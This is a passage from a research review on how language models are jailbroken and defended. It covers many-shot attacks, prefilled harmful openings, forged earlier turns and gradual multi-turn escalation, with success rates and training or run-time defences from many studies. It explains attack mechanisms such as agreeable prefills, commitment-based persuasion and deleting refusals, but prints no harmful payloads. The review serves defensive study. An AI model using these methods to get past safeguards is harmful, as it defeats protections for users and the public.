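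Harmless examples, by contrast, lost their effect after enough supervised training. Before the training, a prompt full of harmless exchanges made a harmless answer more likely, as is normal for in-context learning. The examples apparently stopped mattering because the model already gave such answers and had nothing more to learn from the prompt. Training can therefore flatten the in-context learning curve for the behaviour it teaches while leaving the curve for the behaviour it discourages as steep as before. In the Bayesian account, training changed the model's starting belief but not the weight of each new example.

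Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The researchers trained a smaller version of Claude 2.0, replacing the usual prompts for teaching harmlessness with many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. At first the attacks worked, and the model received low scores for its harmful answers. The intercept rose and the exponent did not change, even when attacks made up half of all the training prompts.

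The reinforcement learning run also exposed a weakness in the measurement, because the NLL of harmless answers rose too, although the model was certainly not becoming less harmless. Anil and colleagues think the model's way of answering had drifted away from the written answers they used to measure NLL. The same drift could explain some of the rise in the NLL of harmful answers, in which case the gain in safety was smaller than it looks. Either way, the main problem is that the training left the exponent unchanged.

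In a summary for general readers, Anil and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". They had more success changing the prompt before it reaches the model, for instance by adding a warning. They acknowledged that a delay might be enough for a model with a limited context window, and that a different kind of fine-tuning might work better.

### A different recipe

In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on about 4,000 examples. These included attacks that elicit answers to harmful questions and attacks that get the assistant to insult the user. Half of the attacks used the model's real role markers, and the other half were pasted transcripts with made-up speaker labels.

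Role-tag stripping, in which the company hosting the model removes real role markers, forces an attacker to fall back on transcripts without them. The researchers measured the effects of stripping alone, training alone, and both together.

They tested 100 attacks from each of four datasets, two of which were not used in training. The longest prompts held 48 examples, or 28 for one of the new datasets. The table gives the share of replies to these longest attacks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate. GPT-4 Turbo, the other judge, mostly gave similar figures.

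| Dataset | Original model | Original, markers stripped | Trained model | Trained, markers stripped | Slope after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, used in training | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% | −0.011 |
| Harmful questions, first new set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% | +0.010 |
| Harmful questions, second new set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% | +0.002 |
| Insults, used in training | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% | +0.001 |

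The slope in the last column is the change in log NLL each time the number of examples doubles, for attacks that used the real markers. A negative slope means longer attacks work better. On three of the four datasets the slope was zero or slightly positive, so adding examples no longer helped the attacks. On the fourth it was still negative, though flatter than before.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to address role confusion directly by adding a fixed pattern to the model's activity to mark every token as the user's or the assistant's. The pattern either had too little effect or disturbed the model's handling of ordinary prompts, and training the model with the pattern in place did not reliably beat plain fine-tuning. A variant of the training flattened the slopes much more. It taught the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful replies as well as the proper reply at the end, which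 they thought would help the model distinguish real speakers from fake ones. They dropped this variant because it might also teach the model to produce harmful replies.

### The projected failure

Ackerman and Panickssery compared the NLL with the model's actual replies and judged that jailbreaks begin when the average NLL per token falls to about 1. The arithmetic above used the NLL of a whole answer, which is on a different scale. The threshold has to come from observed behaviour because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways and the NLL covers only one of them. On the dataset with the negative slope, the trained model would reach the threshold at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, if the measured slope continued.

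They describe this as four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, the full length these models support. The projected failure would take only about a quarter of that length. On this dataset, the recipe seems to have delayed the attack, but not beyond the length of prompt the models can accept.

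The figure of 256 is a rough estimate. It comes from extending the slope at the last measured point, whereas the line fitted to all the points reaches the same level at about 550 examples. Arora and colleagues tested such projections on small models trained on artificial text, fitting several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicting the rest. The ordinary power law had an average error of about 6% of the typical value, and the variant with the extra constant about 11%, although the variant had fitted the complete curves slightly better. A formula that fits the measured points well can therefore still predict poorly for longer prompts.

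A slope this shallow would also make combined attacks more effective. Doubling the number of examples changes the NLL so little that a second jailbreak that lowered it by just 3% would at least halve the number needed. Neither study tried a combined attack on a model trained to resist the many-shot attack.

### What the trained model could still do

A model that refused everything would do well on these tests, so Ackerman and Panickssery checked for side effects. They sampled OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, for 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that look harmful. The trained model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original, and it refused the harmful ones at least as often.

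The test of in-context learning used up to 64 examples of a code that matched a row of sixteen zeros and ones with a row of the words "even" and "odd". The prompt contained no instructions, so the model could learn the code only from the examples. The trained and original models did equally well. This is some evidence that blocking the attack doesn't damage in-context learning, but it comes from a single simple task, and the training data included number-sequence puzzles meant to protect that ability.

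On MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers to open-ended questions over two turns, the trained model averaged 7.73 out of 10 and the original 7.85, a difference well within the margin of error. But in long, harmless conversations, judges who saw both models' replies side by side preferred the original's ordinary answers by more than two to one. The trained model used fewer lists and explained less. For one of two sets of refusals, the judges strongly preferred the trained model, which tended to respond to the particular request instead of giving a stock apology. When judges saw the replies one at a time, they found no significant difference in appropriateness. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that training on a larger and more varied set of harmless conversations would fix the change in style.

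### Why the results might differ

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the made-up speaker labels in their training data. They report that without these labels, the trained model did not generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, because a model trained only on attacks with the standard markers could learn to react to that layout, and training on many layouts would make it more likely to react to the conversation's content instead. But it doesn't explain why Anil and colleagues found an unchanged exponent on attacks quite similar to their training data, where a failure to generalise should have mattered least.

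The length of the training attacks is another possible explanation. Anil and colleagues trained on one to ten examples and tested up to 30, three times the trained length. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to 49 examples for harmful questions and 8 to 65 for insults, but tested only up to 48. They showed that attacks with new questions fail against the trained model, but didn't test whether attacks longer than those in training also fail.

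The length of the training attacks can't easily explain everything either. If Claude had learned to resist only attacks of up to ten examples, its curve should have been flat up to ten and steep afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, two thirds of the distance from one example to 30 lies in the trained range, so a flat stretch there would have lowered the measured exponent. Perhaps a model learns to discount examples only after seeing long attacks in training, and ten examples are too few. No experiment has separated this possibility from the effect of the labels.

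*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that training on short attacks protects against longer ones, though for a different kind of attack. Fu, Ding and colleagues trained five open models to resist strings of odd characters placed after a harmful request. Training on strings of 20 tokens reduced the success of strings of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. For a much simplified model, they proved an upper limit on the error that depends on $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M$ is the length of the attack. That ratio is 0.55 for their jump from 20 to 120 and also for the jump from 10 to 30 made by Anil and colleagues, so by this measure Claude's test was not unusually hard. The results are still compatible, because a higher intercept with the same exponent would also lower the success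 rate at every length. The character strings also don't work by accumulating evidence that the assistant complies, which is what makes length so valuable to a many-shot attacker.

Claude 2.0 was also much more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and larger models have larger exponents for training to reduce. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that stripping role tags worked so well partly because their small model couldn't make sense of unfamiliar labels. Changing the speaker labels did not protect Claude 2.0 and, if anything, made the attack more effective.

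The "original" Llama may already have had some relevant training. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that it had fine-tuned its models on safe replies to prompts full of unsafe demonstrations. According to Meta, this neutralised attacks of up to 256 examples, with little or no effect on over-refusal and most measures of helpfulness. The claim rests on internal tests that outsiders can't repeat, and the detailed results are for Meta's largest model, with 405 billion parameters. The small model still gave inappropriate replies in 96% of the insult tests, whatever training it had received. But a model partly trained against the attack may need only a little more training to reach a flat slope, while Claude 2.0 perhaps started too far from one to reach it.

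The flat slopes on three datasets are a real result, and Anil and colleagues' findings gave little reason to expect them. Still, prompts of up to 48 examples are limited evidence for a claim about length. Ackerman and Panickssery argue that the slope probably won't change in longer prompts, because Anil and colleagues saw no such change up to hundreds of examples. But those longer tests used models without this training, and a model trained on attacks of at most 65 examples could well behave differently at 200. Ackerman and Panickssery add that training on longer attacks might fix any such problem, but the longest attack in the training data would then have to grow with the context window.

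### Longer prompts and newer models

Kim and colleagues give a reason to worry about the untested lengths. They put 50 harmful questions to Llama and Qwen models after filling the prompt with up to 128,000 tokens of examples. When the prompt also told the model to play a role that permits harmful answers, the attack's success rate peaked at 500 to 1,000 tokens, declined, and rose again near the full length of the context window. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until that final rise, which a test that stops at 8,192 tokens would miss.

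In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless filler text worked. Kim and colleagues then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it as an assistant. Before that training, the model was vulnerable to harmful examples but resisted harmless ones. Afterwards, it resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. Very long prompts seem to weaken a model's refusals regardless of content, and training on harmful examples would not obviously help with that. These comparisons all used the role-playing instruction, so the filler may have worked by weakening resistance to that instruction, which makes the attack different from a plain many-shot prompt.

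The plain attack still works on some recent models. With 256 examples, *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) measured average success rates of 68.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.5% on both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5, and zero on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A test at one length can't show whether the last three models are protected by a high intercept or a flat slope. For example, a model with $C = 160$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no floor would have an NLL of 10 at 256 examples. The harmful answer would then have a probability of about 0.005%, which any ordinary test would record as zero. But a window of a million tokens holds about 2,860 examples at 350 tokens each, and with that many the probability would be 5% per try.

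## Can a model be trained to abandon a harmful reply that someone else began?

Researchers showed in 2024 that a model can learn to stop partway through a prefill, a reply whose opening the attacker has written, and refuse. But in early 2026, every open-weight model in the largest test of prefills so far was still vulnerable. A prefill can work with five tokens because it replaces the opening where the model would have refused, whereas a many-shot attack may need hundreds of examples.

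### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced the weakness to ordinary refusal training. They compared two small open assistants, from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma families, with their base models. The Llama assistant began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

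The researchers then gave such openings to the base models. When the Llama base model wrote the whole reply itself, it gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers began the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2%. For Gemma it fell from 85% to 1%. These models had received no refusal training, but they had learned from ordinary text that someone who starts to decline usually goes on declining. The tendency that a prefill exploits can therefore also make a model without refusal training look safe. This means refusal training can reduce harmful answers just by making the first words of a refusal likely.

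To check whether real assistants take this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the assistant's predictions with the base model's at each token of harmful answers. They measured the difference using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so a few words into a harmful answer, the assistant predicts the next word much as the base model does.

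Ordinary safety tests can miss this. Write $h_1$ for the first token of a harmful reply and $h_{>1}$ for the rest. The probability of the whole reply is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose training cuts the probability that the model writes the first token of a harmful answer from 50% to 0.01%, but leaves the probability that it completes the answer after that token at 80%. The model will then give the harmful answer 0.008% of the time when it writes the whole reply itself, but 80% of the time when an attacker supplies the first token.

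Qi and colleagues think the shortcut comes from the training data. People who write model replies for fine-tuning have no reason to write one that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model gets scores for its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would have followed.

### Training a model to turn back

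They remedied this by writing the missing examples. In the password case, a harmful reply might begin "The password is an ordinary word for a". Cutting that reply at a random point and attaching a refusal gives the recovery example "The password is an I can't share that." Neither human writers nor models would produce this unprompted because it is not natural English.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 assistant with the objective

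$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of a harmful reply, and $r$ is the refusal. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives ordinary refusal training. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model does not learn to write the harmful part. The second term pairs harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's replies $y'$ to preserve its ordinary behaviour. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2, and the harmful set contained only 256 examples.

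The table shows the attack success rate when the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer.

| Tokens supplied | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped against attacks that use strings of odd characters, which typically work by making an agreeable opening more likely. The success rate of these attacks fell from 66% to 19% on one set of requests and from 37% to 18% on another. On a test of general helpfulness, judges preferred the model's replies to those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training.

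This was a large effect for a small fine-tuning run. But the longest prefill in the test had 40 tokens, well within the 100 used in training, and all the prefills began straightforward harmful answers. The remaining 3% could also matter if an attacker can try many times.

### How exposed open models remain

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues reported how 50 open-weight models from six providers responded to their 23 kinds of prefill. They used 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a success only if two judge models both rated the answer as seriously harmful.

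Each model has two success rates, one for the single most effective kind of prefill, with five tries per request, and one for an attacker who can use all 23 kinds. Among six recent large set-ups, the best single kind succeeded on more than 90% of requests for four, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, on 74% for GLM-4.7, and on about 32% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. With all 23 kinds available, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model and 75% for that version of Qwen3-Next.

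The gap between 32% and 75% matters for designing a defence because different openings worked on different requests. Training that blocked only the best opening would have left many requests exposed. The kinds of opening also varied greatly in strength, so a defence tested only on polite, generic agreement has faced one of the weakest attacks. "Sure, I can help you with that" succeeded on an average of 20% of requests across the six set-ups. Agreement that named the subject of the request averaged 47%, and the three most effective kinds, all more elaborate, averaged between 67% and 74%.

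Larger models were generally no more resistant to these attacks. Within most families, the attacks succeeded at similar rates across model sizes, and in one family of Qwen reasoning models the larger versions were easier to attack. Struppek and colleagues conclude that training data and safety training matter more than the number of parameters. Resistance to plain requests didn't protect models either, as shown by Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the best at refusing when nobody interfered with its reply.

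Some models that reason before answering partly resisted prefill attacks. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B could reason normally before its final answer, it gave harmful answers to 25% of requests, even with every kind of prefill available. Without that reasoning, it did so for at least 99%. A prefill tailored to the model's usual behavior raised the rate to 92% even with the reasoning left in place. Work on prefilled reasoning, including *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026), suggests that the reasoning stage can protect a model but can also give attackers another target to manipulate.

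Several other reasoning models did refuse in the final answer, but only after writing out harmful detail in their reasoning. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks, since the attacker can read the reasoning. The timing matters even if a model rarely finishes a harmful answer. A model with a 2% chance of abandoning the reply at each token would almost never finish a 500-token answer, but 13% of the time it would still be writing after 100 tokens, which may be enough to reveal the important part.

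The harmful answers may also be of lower quality than the model is capable of. When GPT-OSS 120B had to skip its reasoning, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefill. But Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests depend more on factual knowledge than on reasoning, so the drop in quality offers limited protection.

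Models that companies host themselves can resist these attacks much better. Brůna and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to three models through interfaces that still let users write the start of the assistant's reply. A fixed agreeable opening succeeded on 78% of requests with Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 19% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. An opening that matched the request raised these figures to 83% and 56%. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, each kind of opening succeeded on only 1% of requests.

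The Haiku result shows that a widely used model can resist simple prefills. It doesn't show which part of Anthropic's training was responsible, although Anthropic says it evaluated susceptibility to prefills. Both prefills were forms of agreement, not the more elaborate kinds that worked best on open models.

### Training at every point of the reply

Later methods try to spread refusal further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models on safety examples in stages and measures how strongly this suppresses each token of 200 unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 after standard training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Prefill attacks became less effective, which fits the explanation by Qi and colleagues, since an attack that gets past the opening still meets resistance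 later.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, used a different kind of target. Consistency training teaches a model to treat an altered request as it treats the plain one, and here the alteration was a prefill. The researchers recorded the original model's probabilities for the first token of its reply when nobody had interfered. For a harmful request, those probabilities normally favour the start of a refusal. They then trained the model to give the same probabilities throughout the prefill, by minimising

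$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, q_j\big),$$

where $p_{\text{clean}}$ is the recorded prediction, $q_j$ is the new model's prediction after the first $j$ tokens of the prefill, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between them. A model that learned this perfectly would be as ready to refuse in the middle of the prefill as at the beginning.

The training target comes from the model, so nobody has to write a refusal for each attack. But if the model would have complied with the plain request, the target is bad. Gautam and colleagues added a small amount of ordinary training on refusals to stop the model from drifting towards compliance.

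They built their training prefills from the 23 kinds that Struppek and colleagues had described, then tested the models on 50 attacks using requests from a different collection. They measured how much the prefill increased compliance. After training, this increase fell from 52 percentage points to zero for Llama 3.1 8B and from 36 to zero for Gemma 3 27B. Another table in the paper lists Gemma's starting figure as 52, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the final result. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 59.4% to 58.6%.

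A result of zero means that the prefill gave the attacker no advantage over the plain request, as the strictest reasonable standard of removal requires. But 50 tests are too few to establish this. Even if none of the 50 attacks worked, the true success rate could be about 6%, and a persistent attacker would try many times.

Gautam and colleagues also tried three versions of consistency training that match the model's internal activity on the request instead of its predictions in the reply. These can't work against prefills, because a prefill comes after the request and can't change the model's activity there, so the training has nothing to correct. Two of these versions left Llama's figure at 46 and 50 points, and one of them raised Gemma's from 36 to 80. Adding prediction matching to the third version brought both models' figures to zero.

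Training on other attacks was a poor substitute for training on prefills. When the researchers trained Gemma only on disguised prompts, its figure on the prefill test was 34 points, which is a partial improvement if the starting figure was 52 but almost no change if it was 36.

### What recovery training adds to a larger defence

*INSEP* includes recovery training as one of four parts of its objective. It mainly defends against abliteration, which edits a model's weights to delete the pattern of internal activity that carries refusal. For prefills, it reports how harmful the replies were on a scale from 0 to 1, not success rates. Averaged over eight models with up to 14 billion parameters, the score fell from 0.339 without any defence to 0.036 with *INSEP*.

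The researchers then removed parts of the objective one at a time, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

| Version of the model | Harm score under prefill |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.101 |
| Full method | 0.022 |
| Without recovery training | 0.062 |
| Without the part aimed at abliteration | 0.010 |

Recovery training clearly made this model more resistant to prefills, and the part aimed at abliteration wasn't needed for this. The fall from 0.101 to 0.062 without any recovery examples shows that other parts of the training helped too.

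Adding recovery training to a defence called ReFAT lowered its score on the same model from 0.532 to 0.199, but that was still worse than having no defence. Another method, ART, trains on harmful openings (prefills) by design and scored 0.302. Including prefills in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee protection, because the rest of the training can weaken refusal more than the prefills strengthen it.

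The full method had little effect on Qwen2.5's general knowledge, and over-refusal rose from about 5% to 6%. On Microsoft's Phi-4, over-refusal was about 22%, while none of the eight undefended models exceeded about 10%. The prefills in the tests were new, but they consisted of agreement followed by a line break or a heading. Struppek and colleagues found much stronger kinds of prefill, so Gautam and colleagues trained against a more relevant range of attacks, though they tested fewer cases.

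Recovery training can remove an attack that takes almost no effort and no skill, but when a model's weights are public, a determined person still has other options. Someone who can write the start of a reply on their own machine can usually fine-tune the model too. Before recovery training, the Llama 2 assistant gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests, and Qi and colleagues raised this to 88% with six small updates on harmful examples. Recovery training made the model somewhat more durable, but harmful fine-tuning still worked. *INSEP* reports a similar limit for a small Llama model, which had a harm score of 0.717 with the defence and 0.727 without it after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning.

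### Restoring refusal while the model runs

*J-Anchor* changes the model's internal activity at run time instead of training the model. The method is based on how two signals in that activity, one associated with harm and the other with refusal, change during a prefill. The researchers tracked them using a technique that translates internal activity into related words. Both signals weakened as the prefill grew, but the refusal signal fell to the level seen with harmless requests, while the harm signal stayed above it. The model's activity therefore still reflected that the request was harmful after the tendency to refuse had faded.

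The defence records both signals just before the reply begins, when the attacker hasn't yet supplied any of it. If neither signal is unusually strong, the defence doesn't intervene. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal and strengthens that signal whenever it drops too low, both during the prefill and while the model writes the rest.

The table gives results on one set of 313 harmful requests and over-refusal on 250 harmless ones. Each pair lists the figure without the defence, then the figure with it.

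| Model | Success of short prefills | Success of 500-token prefills | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 7.6% → 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% | 12.0% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% | 6.0% → 6.4% |

These prefills are far longer than the 40-token ones that Qi and colleagues tested. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, was less well protected, and 11.5% of the long attacks on it still succeeded. The initial check on each request was essential for ordinary use. When the researchers removed it from Qwen3.5 4B, the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43%.

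An earlier run-time defence, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), also relies on the model still recognising harm. It inserts the marker that opens an assistant turn partway through the reply and examines the model's internal activity at that point. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart at these markers as they went on, but the ordinary words around the markers gave a much weaker signal. In *J-Anchor*'s comparison, one version of the defence blocked most attacks on the three models in the table but refused 38% to 48% of the harmless requests.

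These findings may explain why Qi and colleagues needed only 256 harmful examples. If the model still represents the request as harmful halfway through a prefill, training only has to connect that representation to a refusal at a point in the reply where the connection is normally weak. Nobody has yet shown that recovery training works this way.

A run-time defence suits a company that hosts a model and wants to keep offering prefills, which some providers have stopped doing. Like an outside filter, it can't protect downloaded weights. The main experiments used attacks that weren't adapted to the defence, so they don't show how well it would work against someone trying to keep the harm signal low. The over-refusal test contained no prefills, so it doesn't show whether developers could still use harmless ones, such as the opening of a multiple-choice answer.

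### Forged replies from earlier turns

In a forged-history attack, the attacker invents an earlier turn in which the model offers harmful help, then answers "yes". The model writes its new reply from the first word, where refusal training has the most effect. But "yes" is harmless on its own, so the model has to recognise from the forged offer what it would be agreeing to. Practice in stopping partway through a harmful reply may not help much with that.

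The closest training results come from Ackerman and Panickssery, whose model learned to break a pattern of at least eight forged exchanges. An attack that relies on one forged offer contains no such pattern and might look quite unlike anything in their training data.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied whether models can tell that earlier words were not theirs. They asked models to choose between pairs of harmless options, such as independent games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model gave the same answer across seven rewordings. They then forged an earlier reply in favour of the other option and had the user ask for a final answer. Safety training might lead a model to abandon a forged reply about weapons because of the subject, but it would not explain why a model abandons one about games.

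The researchers distinguish detection, where the model correctly answers that it did not write the earlier text, from resistance, where it returns to its usual choice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 often did one without the other. When given a forged earlier reply, it resisted without detecting the forgery in 28% of cases and detected the forgery without resisting in 4%. When the researchers instead prefilled the start of its answer, it resisted without detecting the tampering in 12% of cases and detected it without resisting in 28%. Across eight models, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

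A mismatch in style mainly affected whether the model detected a forged answer, while a mismatch with the model's usual preference mainly affected whether it resisted one. A model may therefore return to its usual answer because that answer is strongly established, without recognizing that someone forged the earlier one.

### Could a model's awareness of tampering protect it?

Models already have some ability to detect text inserted into their replies, which training could build on. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own text as inserted. When asked more explicitly, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Warning models in advance that someone might have tampered with their replies increased both detection and resistance.

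However, models seldom used this ability unprompted. Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in existing conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement without being asked. But when asked, Opus 4.6 could distinguish original turns from replacements fairly well.

The warnings also increased false alarms on unaltered text, which could cause problems in ordinary use. Even when an alarm is correct, it's unclear what the model should do, since refusing whenever it noticed words it hadn't written would break many harmless applications.

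Some of the cues were also superficial. In one test, the software had left hidden formatting tags in the assistant's messages, and removing them changed how often models denied writing the text. Some models were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Models were less likely to detect inserted text that imitated their own replies, which an attacker with access to the model can easily collect. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' earlier finding that models rely heavily on style to judge who is speaking.

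Brůna and colleagues suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5's strong resistance is consistent with this kind of awareness. The weak relationship between detection and resistance fits another explanation at least as well, which is that the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is strong enough for it to resume refusing whoever wrote the opening. If so, strengthening that tendency throughout the reply is a better aim for training than teaching a model to identify forgeries. This approach would also apply to gradual escalation, which involves no forgery.

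Training models to recognise prefills would also hinder safety research. Researchers use prefills to put a model in the middle of some misconduct and see whether it continues. In one such test, Claude Opus 4.5 denied having written the earlier turns in 88% of cases when asked, although the test included no genuine misconduct by the model for comparison. A model that recognises the set-up might stop only for that reason, and its good behaviour would then be weak evidence of what it would do after starting the misconduct itself. Recovery training partly avoids this problem because it teaches the model to abandon a harmful reply regardless of who began it.

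## Does training on whole conversations protect against gradual escalation?

To resist gradual escalation, a model has to stop complying partway through a conversation, even though it was right to comply until then. Training can teach this to a useful degree. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) cut the average success rate of seven automated attacks on a small open model from 75% to 14.5%. How much of that improvement involves consistency with earlier statements depends on why escalation works. The simplest experiments on this question use two requests.

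### One small concession

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested seven principles of persuasion on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. One member of the team, the psychologist Robert Cialdini, is known for describing these principles in people. In 28,000 conversations, the team asked the model either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to make a regulated anaesthetic. They used one of the principles in half of the conversations.

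To test commitment, the user first asked the model to call them a "bozo" and, after it did, asked it to call them a "jerk". Compliance with the second request rose from 19% to 100%. For the anaesthetic, an easier first request raised compliance from 0.7% to 100%. Commitment was still the most reliable of the seven principles when the researchers added more insults and drugs.

In the example that Meincke and colleagues give for commitment, the control was the bare request, whereas the controls for the other principles were messages of similar length and tone without the persuasive element. The commitment conversation and its control therefore differed in length and playfulness, as well as in whether the model had already complied. An unrelated exchange before the request would have been a better control. Small changes of wording also had huge effects on this model. It explained how to make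 the anaesthetic 0.7% of the time in the control for commitment and 99.9% of the time in the control for flattery, which praised humans instead of the model.

In a larger study from May 2026, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues held 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. The requests concerned six regulated substances. Asking first about a related, easier substance raised compliance from 47% to 83%, counting partial answers such as a list of ingredients without quantities. The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes explained in a pilot test, so the percentages show how far an earlier concession can raise compliance with borderline requests, not how often models give dangerous help in general.

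The published example for commitment again uses the bare request as its control, but another part of the study suggests that compliance depends on who supplied the first answer. In the test of reciprocity (returning a favour), the user gave the model instructions for an easier substance and then asked about the restricted one. The models complied in 24% of cases if the user had photographed the instructions and 31% if the user had copied them out by hand. Both figures are below the 47% for the bare request, so related chemistry in the prompt was apparently not enough to raise compliance. When the model had written the easier instructions itself, the figure was 83%. The researchers did not design these two tests to be compared, and the wording differs, but the pattern fits the statistical account, since a user's text is much weaker evidence of how the assistant behaves than one of its own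 replies.

A jump of this size can also occur without an earlier concession. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, a report on the study, describes a test in which a single message asked a question about a steroid and presented it as coming from either a stranger or "your sister". Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time with the stranger and 66% with the sister. Consistency is one of several social cues that can influence these models.

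### How often escalation succeeds

Full attacks use many more steps. *Foot-In-The-Door: A Multi-turn Jailbreak for LLMs* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the 2024 attack of nearly the same name by Wang and colleagues, plans twelve requests of rising severity for each goal. When the model refuses one, the program deletes that request from the conversation. It then either inserts an intermediate step or appeals directly to consistency, by pointing out that the model's last reply did not fully match the request and asking for a better one.

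Weng and colleagues report average success rates of 94% and 91% on two standard sets of harmful requests, across seven models including GPT-4o. They allowed three attempts per request, and an attack took 16 queries on average. The program deletes the model's refusals from the conversation, leaving only genuine replies in which the model cooperated. An attacker who can't edit the conversation would have to leave the refusals in, and these might make further refusals more likely.

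Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, measured how conversation history affects the rate of harmful answers. They generated 1,500 five-message conversations from two templates, one for illegal activities and one for offensive content. They sent the last message once after the other four exchanges and once by itself. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model | Illegal activities: last message alone | With history | Offensive content: last message alone | With history |
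|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7 | 33.5 | 88.0 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9 | 43.9 | 78.8 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6 | 24.1 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8 | 14.4 | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly immune to the attack, and the conversation history, if anything, made it safer. But the attack was a fixed script that did not adapt to the model's replies, so resisting it does not show that the model resists escalation in general. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did badly against a more varied set of attacks. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, assembled 10,389 conversations of two to six messages covering 2,665 harmful goals. On Flash-Lite, 68% to 70% of these conversations worked on the first try, depending on the judge, and about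 89% worked within ten tries.

Those rates are high partly because of how Song and colleagues built the collection. They trained models to write attacks, tested the attacks on several target models, kept the ones that usually worked, and trained the attack-writing models again on those. The collection is therefore useful for hard tests, but its success rates are a poor estimate of what an average attacker would achieve.

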